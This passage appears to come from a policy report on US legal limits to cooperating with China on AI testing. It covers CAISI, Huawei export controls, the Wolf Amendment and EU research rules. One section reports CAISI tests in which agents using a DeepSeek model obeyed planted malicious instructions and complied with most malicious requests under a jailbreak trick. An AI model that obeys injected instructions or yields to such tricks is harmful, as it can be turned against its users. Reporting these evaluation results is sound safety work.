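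In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack because the two countries share no criteria for giving notice or responding. A first message of two sentences would reduce that danger without giving away any secrets. But Beijing might not believe it, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack could also call it an accident. The warning would be more convincing if it included network addresses that Chinese engineers could check for themselves.

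#### What CAISI could supply under the House bill

CAISI could supply much of the technical detail, but under H.R. 9363 it would have to go through an intermediary, such as the National Security Council. CAISI's staff could also sit beside the official who runs the channel and draft the answers, since only the official would be communicating with China.

Company secrets would be a second obstacle. The House bill might entitle CAISI to share a developer's information with an ally, but not with China, so CAISI would want the company's consent before sending its information to Beijing. A company whose agent was attacking foreign ports would probably consent quickly, but settling this beforehand in the testing agreement would be safer. The Senate bill's limit on company material is stricter and, read literally, might stop CAISI from passing the details even to the White House.

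Follow-up questions would cause the most trouble. If Chinese engineers blocked the known addresses and the agent moved elsewhere, they would need new information within minutes. Passing every question through two sets of diplomats would be too slow. A direct call between CAISI and China's computer emergency team would be much better, but the agent might break into the next port before a cautious lawyer approved the call.

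If a Chinese model attacked American ports, CAISI could often download a copy and study it at once, because many leading Chinese models have open weights. China's testers could not do the same with an unreleased American model, so Beijing has more to gain from technical detail in the warnings. Washington would mostly need to know that the attack was an accident and when it began.

### What CAISI has learned without Chinese help

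CAISI has already learned a good deal about Chinese models without contact with Chinese institutes. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyberattacks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

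The differences in security were larger. In CAISI's tests, agents that used DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on 12 times as often, on average, as agents that used the American models. When testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models did.

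These warnings are useful to anyone who plans to build on DeepSeek, but CAISI chose the tests and also has a mandate to promote American AI. A DeepSeek engineer might object that the choice of attack favoured the American models. No Chinese testers took part, so none could raise that objection before publication.

In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the scores into a single estimate of ability and concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results suggested a smaller gap. Some of CAISI's tests used unpublished questions, so its results may be more accurate.

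But different test conditions could also explain part of the gap, as they did for Singapore's low mathematics score in the Network's first joint test. The Network's testers compared their code and settings, but CAISI and DeepSeek have not publicly done so. Even a limited exchange about prompts, time limits and grading could show how much of the eight-month gap is real, without requiring CAISI to reveal its secret questions.

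The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 also needed no help from a Chinese institute. Testing without such help works well for judging how dangerous a released Chinese model is, which is the question that most concerns American officials.

Testing public weights works much less well for anything that a company keeps internal. CAISI cannot download a model that a Chinese company has not released, and a test of public weights does not show what safeguards the company uses on its own service. Testers also cannot learn from the weights whether the model misbehaved during training, whether its developer noticed or what the developer did about it. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials made a similar case in July 2026, arguing that talks could give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

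Talks would not guarantee honest answers, since both Chinese and American officials could withhold the worst incidents. EconoTimes reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that do not reveal sensitive details, though he warned that distrust could hold them back. Abiri argued that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong.

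The case for contact would become stronger if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights. CAISI can manage without Chinese testers largely because companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of their best models. They do so for commercial reasons and could stop, or Beijing could tell them to. CAISI would then know about as little about China's leading models as China's testers know about America's.

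## Huawei and the standards bodies: an export control that had to be amended

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted American trade with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, mainly in goods such as chips and software. The restriction also left American engineers unsure what they could say in meetings that Huawei attended, and some companies stopped contributing to international technical standards. The department needed three new rules, in 2020, 2022 and 2024, to undo that effect. The episode shows how an exclusion rule can stop technical discussion that the government wants to continue.

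### When a conversation is an export

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover knowledge as well as goods. "Technology" here means information for developing, making or using a product, and it can take the form of "written or oral communication", according to the bureau's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022). An engineer can therefore export technology by explaining a design over the telephone to someone abroad. Explaining it to a foreigner in the United States, other than a green-card holder, also counts as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

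Whether sharing information requires a licence depends on the information, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The Commerce Control List names sensitive items and gives the reasons for controlling each one. Anything else under the regulations is classified as EAR99 and can go to most countries without a licence.

The Entity List overrides that freedom. It names companies and other bodies that the government has reasonable cause to believe are acting, or may act, against American security or foreign policy. Huawei's entry required a licence for everything subject to the regulations, including EAR99 information, and the bureau's stated policy was to review applications with a presumption of denial.

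Two exemptions from the regulations matter for researchers, one for published information and one for fundamental research. Published information is anything available to the public without limits on passing it on, even if readers have to pay for it. Fundamental research is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results the researchers intend to publish, provided they have not accepted secrecy restrictions.

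Suppose an American chip designer has dinner in Geneva with a Huawei engineer. She needs no licence to discuss a paper she published last year. But because Huawei is on the Entity List, she does need one to describe an unpublished design change that her company made to fix an overheating problem, even if the change is only EAR99 information. She could probably have told a Chinese student in California the same thing without a licence, since EAR99 information can usually go to China.

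### IEEE and the peer reviewers

The bureau listed Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on 16 May 2019, and added 46 more affiliates in August. The listing complicated standards work from the start, because Huawei belonged to many of the groups involved. A standard for mobile networks or Wi-Fi lets one company's phone work with another's equipment, so competitors have to write it together, and they bring unpublished measurements and half-finished proposals to the meetings.

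Within a week, the bureau issued a temporary licence that allowed companies to work with Huawei on 5G standards in recognised bodies. One of the new licensing rules named IEEE, a New York-based engineering society with members in more than 160 countries. IEEE publishes journals as well as the Wi-Fi standards, and its lawyers were worried about the journals. Before publishing a paper, an editor sends the confidential manuscript to outside experts, and sending it to one who worked for Huawei might count as an export.

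IEEE therefore asked its editors to stop using reviewers from Huawei. It said in a statement on 29 May that the regulations barred Huawei's staff from some activities "not generally open to the public", as quoted in Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts*. The next day the China Computer Federation said it would suspend cooperation with IEEE's publications division, according to siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*.

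The US government told IEEE on 31 May that export controls did not apply to its publishing, and IEEE announced on 2 June that it had lifted its restriction on Huawei employees serving as peer reviewers, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process*. IEEE's president later wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE President's Column* that reports of a total ban were wrong, and that its meetings, conferences and standards work had stayed open to Huawei throughout. IEEE had excluded the reviewers for only a few days to avoid heavy penalties, but the government did not consider their participation a violation.

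Companies in standards bodies waited much longer for a clear answer. In August 2019 the bureau removed the 5G permission from the temporary licence, saying that existing rules were enough. It also posted an advisory opinion on how the exemption for published information applied to standards work. Ten months later it withdrew the opinion and issued the first of its three corrections.

### Three corrections

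| | June 2020 | September 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Americans could share | Low-level technology | Low-level technology and software, some encryption | Same as 2022 |
| With whom | Huawei and 114 affiliates | Most of the Entity List | Anyone taking part |
| In what setting | A recognised standards organisation | Work on a voluntary standard meant for publication | Also work on published or compulsory standards |
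| Legal form | Exception in Huawei's list entries | Exception to the Entity List | Outside the regulations |

"Low-level" here means EAR99 information and items that the Control List restricts only for anti-terrorism reasons.

According to a Commerce statement quoted in International Trade Compliance Update, the 2020 correction was meant to let American companies contribute to standards bodies "despite Huawei's pervasive participation." But it covered no one else on the Entity List. An American engineer could explain a proposal to Huawei but might break the law if someone from another listed company was listening. The engineer often could not tell who was listening, because standards meetings generally identify the country behind a proposal but not each participant's employer.

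The bureau received 22 relevant comments on this rule, mostly from industry associations and standards organisations. All generally supported the change, but most said companies were still uncertain. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) wrote that the list had "particularly affected" its members because so many of them took part in standards work.

In 2022 the bureau stopped trying to define a standards organisation and instead defined the activity as developing, adopting or applying a standard that is intended for publication. It also added software and some encryption technology. Communications standards can hardly do without encryption, which the Control List restricts more tightly than other low-level technology. Gesmer Updegrove, a law firm that had requested changes, wrote in *Dept. of Commerce Gives Industry What It Asked For Regarding Entity List* (2022) that the rule gave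 it and other commenters "virtually everything" they had asked for.

The bureau had described the exemption as covering the whole Entity List, but it applied only to entities listed under one provision. Since June 2020 the bureau had added more than 400 entities under other provisions. The exemption also did not lift separate restrictions on military users and on Russia and Belarus. Its wording seemed to exclude work on standards that were already public, such as testing whether products comply with them, and it expressly excluded compulsory standards. One commenter expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend.

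The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) solved most of this by removing qualifying discussions from the scope of the regulations. The information must still be low-level or concern the specified encryption, and the work must concern a standard that is published or that the participants intend to publish. If both conditions hold, nobody has to check who else is taking part. The bureau gave the example of the International Civil Aviation Organization, where American and Russian officials both help set safety standards for aircraft.

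The chip designer in Geneva would still need a licence to discuss the design change over dinner, but she could describe it without a licence in a working group to show that a proposed standard would make phones overheat.

### What the restriction cost

According to the bureau's 2024 account, American companies stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, and those bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. The bureau concluded that giving up American influence over standards was a much greater threat to national security than giving listed companies access to low-level technology.

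The account contains no figures on attendance, proposals or leadership posts. Much of the evidence came from companies and standards bodies that wanted looser rules, and the pandemic would have kept many people away from meetings in the United States anyway. But agencies rarely admit that their own rules have harmed national security, and this one did in 2022 and again in 2024. There is therefore strong evidence that companies held back, but not that the United States lost lasting influence over any particular standard.

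The export control also harmed security. One commenter said that its organisation missed urgent information about cyber incidents because sharing it did not count as standards work. Another warned that large companies on the list might not disclose the software flaws they found. The 2024 rule only partly fixed this, because it covers discussion of incidents only when it helps to develop, apply or maintain a standard.

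Officials who defended the restriction mostly pointed to the limits that remained. Thea Rozman Kendler, the assistant secretary in charge of export controls, said that the 2022 rule "continues to prevent technology transfers that harm our national security", according to HSToday. More sensitive technology still needed a licence, as did private conversations outside standards work. On this view the listing was worth its drawbacks, because the bureau could exempt standards meetings without letting Huawei buy American chips.

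The Americans' original silence is harder to defend on the grounds that Huawei learned more from the meetings than they did, because Huawei would have stayed and helped write the standards whether or not the Americans spoke.

### Where AI institutes resemble standards bodies

The institutes' work most closely resembles standards work when they write guidance for publication. The Network's July 2026 document on evaluation would probably count as a standard under the 2024 rule, which includes guidelines "for common and repeated use". If a Chinese institute helped to draft the next one, an American company could contribute unpublished low-level results without a licence, even if the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is on the Entity List, took part.

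The 2024 rule lifts an export control, but it would not give CAISI's director permission under H.R. 9363 to work with an institute in an adversary state. The House bill has no exemption for standards work like the one Commerce eventually wrote, although the Senate bill protects individuals who take part in standards bodies.

Standards work also includes joint tests. At a "plugfest", competing companies privately connect unreleased products to find out why they fail to work together, and each pair exchanges only the details needed to find the fault. In the Network's first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean teams similarly compared code to explain Singapore's low mathematics score. The 2024 rule seems to cover plugfests, even though the companies keep the details confidential, because the purpose is to apply a standard. A joint AI test could also qualify if it helped to develop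 or apply a published standard and used only low-level information.

The comparison does not apply to an institute's secrets. The bureau decided that low-level technology was safe enough to share. That decision does not justify sharing questions about making a biological weapon or a list of attacks that defeat a model's safeguards, and writing a standard rarely requires either.

Excluding a foreign adversary also affects the United States differently in the Network than in standards bodies. Standards bodies are open, so Huawei kept its place while American companies held back. The Network chooses its own members, so it can leave China out while the United States keeps its seat. CAISI would face the same problem as those companies mainly at open meetings, or at workshops where the host had invited a Chinese institute.

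A bar on four states is much easier to apply than a list of hundreds of companies whose employees may not say where they work, because institutes know whom they are dealing with. Under H.R. 9363, it is harder to decide which kinds of contact count as sharing or collaborating, and a mistake there would be harder to correct. The bureau took five years to amend regulations it had the power to rewrite itself. CAISI's director would have no such power over a statute, so an error would last until Congress fixed it or the section expired.

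### Model weights, technical help and rented chips

Current AI export controls restrict computing power much more than knowledge. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which imposed a worldwide licence requirement on advanced chips and new controls on the weights of some closed models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. Cloud companies were also supposed to ask whether a customer planned to export a model trained on their computers, and to apply for a licence if the export required one, as Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explained.

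The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally removed most of the rule, including the Control List entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The list now has no entry specifically for weights. Published weights are outside the regulations, like other published information. Khawam points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Unpublished weights are probably still subject to the general rules, so an American company would need a licence to send them to a company on the Entity List.

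An institute's unpublished test set would probably fall under the same general rules. If it contained technology on the Control List, such as details of how to produce a dangerous pathogen, showing it to a visiting Chinese tester could be a deemed export that needed a licence.

Controls on technical help apply to what a person does, even if no American technology is transferred. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence for certain work that supports advanced chipmaking in China. The bureau revised these limits a year later to avoid "unintended impacts", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Similar limits apply to help with weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence. None of these limits is aimed at AI evaluation, so an American could probably teach Chinese testers a published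 grading method without a licence.

The newest control covers remote computing. Chinese companies had been using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply such chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres already providing that much have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

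Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, would reach it. A joint test between institutes would normally need far fewer, although those chips might count towards a data centre's total if other Chinese customers used the same site.

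The bureau has eased some of the controls. Since January 2026 it has considered applications to sell China some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The conditions include independent testing in the United States and safeguards against remote access by others.

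The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury also leads the AI talks with Beijing, so it is restricting China's access to computing power while discussing with China how to test advanced models.

The rule also affects Singapore, a member of the Network. Shipments of advanced chips there now need a licence unless they are for a company headquartered in the United States, because the bureau sees a high risk that buyers in Singapore will pass the chips on. A supplier might therefore need a licence before it could sell Singapore's institute chips for its tests.

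Unlike the location test in H.R. 9363, the chip rules depend on where an organisation is headquartered, so they would still treat a Chinese institute's office in Singapore as Chinese.

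## NASA, the US–China science agreement and Horizon Europe: barring a country or barring a subject

Export controls limit what Americans may share with China, whoever pays for the work. Governments can also restrict cooperation by refusing to fund it. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment has stopped NASA from spending money on most joint work with China, whatever the subject. The US–China Science and Technology Agreement still supports joint research, but since December 2024 it has excluded AI. Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, excludes Chinese organisations from some kinds of project and some fields, including AI.

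### What the Wolf Amendment forbids

Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, wrote the provision in 2011 when he chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, and Congress has renewed it every year since. The fiscal 2026 text in the Congressional Record (2026) bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from using their funds to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" or with Chinese-owned companies, unless a new law specifically authorises the activity. NASA also may not pay to host official Chinese visitors at its sites.

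The first version had no exceptions, but Congress soon added a certification route. NASA or OSTP must now consult the FBI before certifying that the activity will "pose no risk" of giving China technology or information that matters to national or economic security, and that its staff will not knowingly deal with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. They must send the certification to the FBI and the appropriations committees at least 30 days before the activity, with the agenda, main participants, place and time, but Congress does not vote on it. The text makes NASA or OSTP the certifying body, although Wolf's foreword to the House Select Committee on China's *Research Security for America's Future in Space* gives that role to the FBI.

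The standard is severe because an official has to certify that there is no risk, so even a small risk, or one worth taking, rules out certification. The text has no exemption for emergencies or safety.

Congress may not be able to enforce such a bar against the president. In May 2011 President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, held talks with Chinese officials despite the new law. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not constitutionally stop the president from using OSTP for diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded that OSTP had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks. A president could make the same argument against H.R. 9363.

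The Wolf Amendment could already affect CAISI, because three of CAISI's senior officials were due to report to Michael Kratsios, who runs OSTP. If OSTP employed them, the amendment would restrict their dealings with China even if the House bill never passed. The Treasury, which leads the AI talks with Beijing, faces no such restriction. The same spending law requires the Commerce Department to report to Congress every quarter on its employees' official trips to China, so Congress should already hear about any visit by CAISI's staff.

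### What "bilateral" leaves open

The law does not define "bilateral". NASA's *PRC FAQ for ROSES*, a guide for applicants for its research grants, treats a paper as bilateral if all its authors work in the United States or China. If one author works in a third country, the paper generally counts as multilateral and NASA's money may support it. Grantees may discuss science with Chinese researchers, attend some large international conferences in China and use public Chinese data. They may not make any agreement with a Chinese organisation to get data, even an oral one.

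NASA bars researchers based on their employer, not their citizenship. A Chinese citizen at an American university may work on a NASA project, but a researcher affiliated with a Chinese state institution may not.

The third-country rule is easy to apply but has little to do with risk, since adding a French co-author does not make a radar design less useful to the Chinese army. The House Select Committee on China found a 2019 radar paper by researchers at the University of Houston and a Chinese defence laboratory that acknowledged Japanese satellite data. The committee doubted that using public data from Japan made the work multilateral. It was also unsure how to treat the University of Nottingham Ningbo China, a joint venture that operates under Chinese law but is affiliated with a British university.

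NASA staff have sometimes read the law too broadly. In 2013 its Ames Research Center turned away Chinese nationals who wanted to attend a conference on the Kepler space telescope, and some American astronomers announced a boycott. Wolf wrote to NASA that his amendment mainly restricted bilateral dealings and did not cover individuals unless they represented the Chinese government. A separate, temporary NASA limit on visitors from several countries added to the confusion. NASA reversed the decision and let the scientists apply again. Ames, like IEEE six years later, had excluded more people than the law required.

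Researchers faced similar uncertainty in 2026. According to *Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), NASA told some grantees that papers with Chinese co-authors might break the rule. Northwestern University advised that nobody with connections to Chinese institutions could take part in NASA-funded work. NASA denied changing its interpretation. But a cautious university has good reason to be stricter than the law requires, because NASA can respond to a breach by ending an award or referring the university for possible debarment from federal funding (Case Western Reserve University, *NASA Restrictions on Bilateral Activities with China*).

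### Moon rocks and collision warnings

China's Chang'e-5 mission brought lunar samples to Earth in December 2020, and China later invited foreign scientists to apply for them. In late 2023 NASA used the certification route to let researchers it funds apply. In April 2025 China's space agency chose seven institutions from six countries to receive samples, including Brown University and Stony Brook University in the United States. The risk was unusually easy to judge because the rocks could be studied in the United States without sending any American technology to China.

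NASA's certificate covered only the Chang'e-5 samples, not the first material from the far side of the moon, which Chang'e-6 returned in 2024. Each new mission needs a new decision, but NASA could have certified another exchange. *Wolf Amendment Can't Curb China's Space Feats* (Hu and Tang, 2024), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, therefore overstated the restriction when it presented cooperation as illegal for American scientists.

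The two countries have also exchanged safety information. In early 2021 NASA obtained orbital data for China's Tianwen-1 spacecraft to check for possible collisions around Mars. In October 2025 a NASA official said that China's space agency had warned NASA of a possible satellite collision for the first time, and had offered to move its own satellite. NASA could arrange a planned exchange of orbital data within the 30-day rule, but there isn't time for that when a collision is expected the next day. Urgent warnings therefore depend on legal cover arranged in advance, or on lawyers accepting that a short warning is not "coordination".

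A rescue would need much more contact. The Space Review, an online magazine, considered whether an American capsule could help a stranded Chinese crew and named the Wolf Amendment as one obstacle. The larger problem was that SpaceX's Dragon and China's Shenzhou have different docking systems. American and Chinese engineers would have to solve this together, and the law makes it hard for them to start before an emergency.

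### The evidence that supporters offer

Wolf's main reasons were China's human rights abuses, its secrecy and its efforts to acquire foreign technology for military use. The House Select Committee on China adds that China's civilian and military space work is so closely linked that help for one is likely to reach the other. The committee also complains that China benefits from open research abroad while restricting foreign access to its own, including its largest database of academic papers.

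The committee's May 2026 report has the most detailed evidence on compliance. NASA told the committee that there had been fewer than 50 certifications, or roughly three a year. A search of ten years of publications found more than 2,000 papers to check. Some had only used NASA's public data, but the committee judged that hundreds were actual or potential violations. One was a 2020 plasma physics paper that a NASA employee and others wrote with the Harbin Institute of Technology. Harbin is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", universities with close ties to China's armed forces.

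A joint paper is evidence that people worked together, but not that they shared anything sensitive, and its results are public anyway. The committee responds that collaborators also pass on unpublished know-how. Its best example is a University of Delaware professor who worked on satellite radar images. In December 2024 the university settled allegations that it had failed to disclose his ties to China, including a job at a Chinese university, while he had a NASA grant. The committee found that he had also been the scientific lead on a Chinese radar satellite, and that the two jobs seemed to overlap. It did not establish that American-funded work had gone into the satellite.

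The number of certificates may be small because researchers ignored the rule, as the committee suspects. *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026) quotes an analysis with another explanation, that NASA's leaders may have avoided proposing joint projects because of the bureaucracy. Both are probably true. The bar seems to have worked well on NASA's leaders, whom Congress watches closely, but poorly on university scientists, whom NASA hardly monitored. NASA has since set up a research security office, and the House Select Committee on China praised NASA's cooperation in *Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026).

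### Did exclusion help China's space programme?

Some critics think the amendment pushed China to build its own programme and find other partners. Hung, in *Did Exclusion Ignite China's Drive to Compete in Space Station Technology?*, points out that China put its own station into orbit in 2021, ten years after the amendment. China is also the only country to have brought back samples from the far side of the moon, and it plans a permanent lunar base by 2040, according to CNN's *This year could mark a space-race tipping point* (2026).

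The timing is weak evidence that exclusion caused this. China's leaders approved a plan that included a space station in 1992, and the United States had kept China out of the International Space Station before Wolf wrote his amendment. Exclusion may have given Beijing another reason to fund a programme it already wanted. It clearly did not keep China from catching up, though a supporter could reply that the law had the more modest aim of stopping American taxpayers from helping.

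In *Argument That the Wolf Amendment Should Be Repealed*, Hart (2025) wrote that the amendment had almost eliminated space diplomacy as a tool for managing US relations with China. He proposed first negotiating a new space science agreement that serves American interests, then repealing the amendment. *Bad Idea*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, described the amendment as a significant hindrance to joint civil projects, even though it does not prohibit all of them. An essay in The Space Review argued that the amendment also deters private companies, although its text does not mention them.

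Congress is considering a firmer version. PolicyRisk's *Frank Wolf Space Security Act* describes a separate bill by Rep. Daniel Webster that would also cover the National Space Council but still allow certified exceptions.

### A proposal to close the multilateral gap

In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a much wider rule. It would stop federal grants from supporting any "bilateral or multilateral collaboration" with foreign adversaries and several other groups of countries, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed Rule Would Fundamentally Impact Federal Grant and Financial Assistance Framework* (2026). Adding a partner from a third country would no longer make a project acceptable. A law or a political appointee could allow exceptions.

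Zhang reported that Stand Up for Science, an advocacy group, objected that federally funded Americans might have to leave a large international project if a Chinese researcher joined it. Hundreds of other partners would be unlikely to leave with them. As with Huawei, the Chinese participants would stay and the Americans would lose access to the results.

Congress blocked the rule until 11 December 2026, according to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*. The rule concerns grants and similar awards, so it would not govern CAISI's own staff, but it could restrict universities that work for CAISI under such an award.

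### The science agreement: keeping China, removing AI

The United States and China signed their science agreement in 1979. It provides a general framework for cooperation between government agencies and has also encouraged universities and laboratories to work together. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* credits it with major advances in health and environmental technology. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) judges that China has probably gained more from it, but that the United States now has more to learn because Chinese research has improved so much.

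After two temporary extensions, the United States and China signed an amended version of their science agreement on 13 December 2024. It covers only basic research and excludes the development of critical and emerging technologies, according to *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024). *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024), an article in a Chinese state magazine, lists artificial intelligence and semiconductors among the exclusions. The agreement still covers climate, oceanography, geology, and data on influenza and air quality. A State Department official gave earthquake sensor data as another example, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

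The amended agreement adds protections for researchers' safety and security and strengthens the terms on transparency and "data reciprocity", according to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*. Under reciprocity, American scientists who share measurements should get comparable data in return, which addresses the committee's complaint about one-sided openness without ending the exchange.

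VOA reported that the agreement took effect retroactively from August 2024 and lasts five years. It will therefore run until August 2029 unless a government ends it early.

Removing a subject from the agreement ends the agreement's support for joint work on that subject but does not make the work illegal. Less than two years after removing AI, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks. Including a subject does not override other laws either. The original agreement covered space, but NASA still has to follow the Wolf Amendment.

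The US–China science agreement sensibly still covers earthquakes and influenza, since each country needs the other's data to protect its own people. Some AI risks are similar, such as an agent that spreads across borders, but the agreement excludes AI as a technology to protect and makes no exception for cooperation on its dangers.

### Horizon Europe: both tests at once

Horizon Europe has a budget of €93.5 billion for 2021 to 2027. The European Commission adopted rules for the programme's last two years on 11 December 2025, according to AcademicJobs' *What the Horizon Europe Policy Shift Means for EU-China Research Ties*. The rules bar Chinese organisations from all "Innovation Actions", projects that bring a product closer to use by building prototypes or running trials. The stated concerns are loss of intellectual property, technology leakage and wider geopolitical risks.

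Sources differ on how far the exclusion extends to "Research and Innovation Actions", which produce earlier-stage knowledge. Corvinus University's *Key changes in the Horizon Europe 2026-2027 Work Programme* describes exclusion as the general rule there too, while AcademicJobs says it applies only in sensitive areas. On either account, it covers AI, semiconductors, quantum technology, biotechnology and 5G. UKRO's *Summary of EC Webinar on Novelties in the Implementation Strategy* says the restrictions also apply to organisations based in Europe but controlled from China.

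An earlier draft would have excluded the Seven Sons from the whole programme and closed its sections on health, on security, and on digital technology, industry and space to every Chinese organisation. Those sections make up half of the programme, according to Science|Business' *EU plans to ban Chinese universities from half of Horizon Europe*. Naming particular universities targets those with the closest military ties, but the list needs updating as those ties change.

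The rules list AI as a whole, so a project to test models for dangerous behaviour seems to face the same restriction as one to make them more capable. But the rules govern only who may join EU-funded projects. The EU's AI Office could still warn a Chinese institute about a dangerous model or attend a workshop with its staff.

### One exchange under each rule

Suppose CAISI and CAICT, the Chinese state testing body, wanted to compare their time limits and grading methods for a model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, without exchanging secret questions.

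If a rule like the Wolf Amendment covered CAISI, the institute would need a certificate and 30 days' notice before an exchange with CAICT. It could invite Singapore's institute, which would probably make the exchange multilateral and remove the need for a certificate. The US–China science agreement would not support the exchange, because the exchange would be about AI. Under Horizon Europe's rules, CAICT could not join a funded AI project, but the two institutes could share findings outside one.

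Suppose they wanted instead to exchange a list of attacks that defeat a model's safeguards. The answers would be much the same, although this exchange is far more dangerous. The Wolf Amendment still wouldn't apply, because Singapore would be taking part, though export controls might stop the exchange. Under the science agreement and Horizon Europe, it would again count simply as AI. A subject test works for the science agreement because earthquakes and semiconductors are different fields. An AI institute works almost entirely on AI, so a useful test would have to distinguish between subjects within AI, such as grading methods and weapons questions.

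| | Wolf Amendment | Science agreement | Horizon Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the bar | A bilateral activity with China or a Chinese-owned company | A critical or emerging technology | Chinese location or control, plus the type of project or field |
| Who can lift it | Congress, or NASA and OSTP by certification | The two governments, by amending the agreement | The European Commission, by changing the work programme |
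| Safety matters | No exemption, though some warnings have passed | Earthquake and influenza data stay in, AI does not | No general exemption for AI safety, but the bar covers only funded projects |

The foreign clause in H.R. 9363 most resembles the Wolf Amendment, because it restricts one small agency's dealings with named states on every subject. But the Wolf Amendment is legally stronger, because it forbids spending, whereas the House clause on its face only withholds permission. The amendment also covers universities that receive NASA funding, while the House clause applies only to CAISI's director.

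The House clause is stricter in other ways. It has no certification route, and inviting an ally would not make a joint test with a Chinese institute acceptable. Congress could add a certification route in a few lines, but NASA's experience suggests that officials would seldom use it if they had to certify "no risk" a month in advance.

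## Foreign researchers in American laboratories: what screening gained and cost

American research-security rules mostly concern who pays an individual researcher, who else employs them and what they have promised in return, whereas Horizon Europe and the Wolf Amendment keep organisations out of projects. The research-security rules would shape talent exchanges under H.R. 9363, because anyone CAISI wanted to host would also need NIST's permission to work there. In early 2026 NIST also began to limit how long foreign researchers could stay, starting with those from countries it considered high-risk. It partly backed down within weeks, after staff and members of Congress objected.

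### The rules, from 1985 to 2026

President Reagan set the basic rule in September 1985, when officials feared that the Soviet bloc was using American science to build weapons. Under the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires secrecy, the funding agency must classify the work, and should decide this before awarding the money. The directive cites a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, which found that the Soviet Union had acquired a lot of American technology, but that universities and open science were a minor source of it.

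So a foreign visitor can normally join any unclassified project whose results the laboratory plans to publish. At CAISI that would include work on a new method for grading AI agents, but not on a secret set of cyberattack questions. The directive also makes an exception for restrictions in "applicable U.S. Statutes", so Congress can still impose rules like the Wolf Amendment.

In January 2021 President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum 33* (NSPM-33), which added disclosure rules for researchers with federal funding. They must report their jobs and affiliations, their other support, any part in a foreign government's talent programme, and any other posts, even unpaid ones. "Support" includes free laboratory space or students as well as money. A researcher who hides something can lose the grant, be barred from future funding or face prosecution. The memorandum also requires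 agencies to vet foreign visitors and host them securely.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) points out that research security rules cover relationships and behaviour, whereas classification and export controls cover information. A visitor with links to a Chinese university may still be welcome, but hiding those links is an offence in itself.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 went beyond disclosure and banned some relationships outright. It bars agencies from funding a research proposal if one of the main researchers belongs to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". The definition in the U.S. Code's *Title 42* has two parts, and a programme must meet both:

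- It rewards the researcher in return for something improper, such as passing on unpublished data, recruiting colleagues or hiding the arrangement from an employer.
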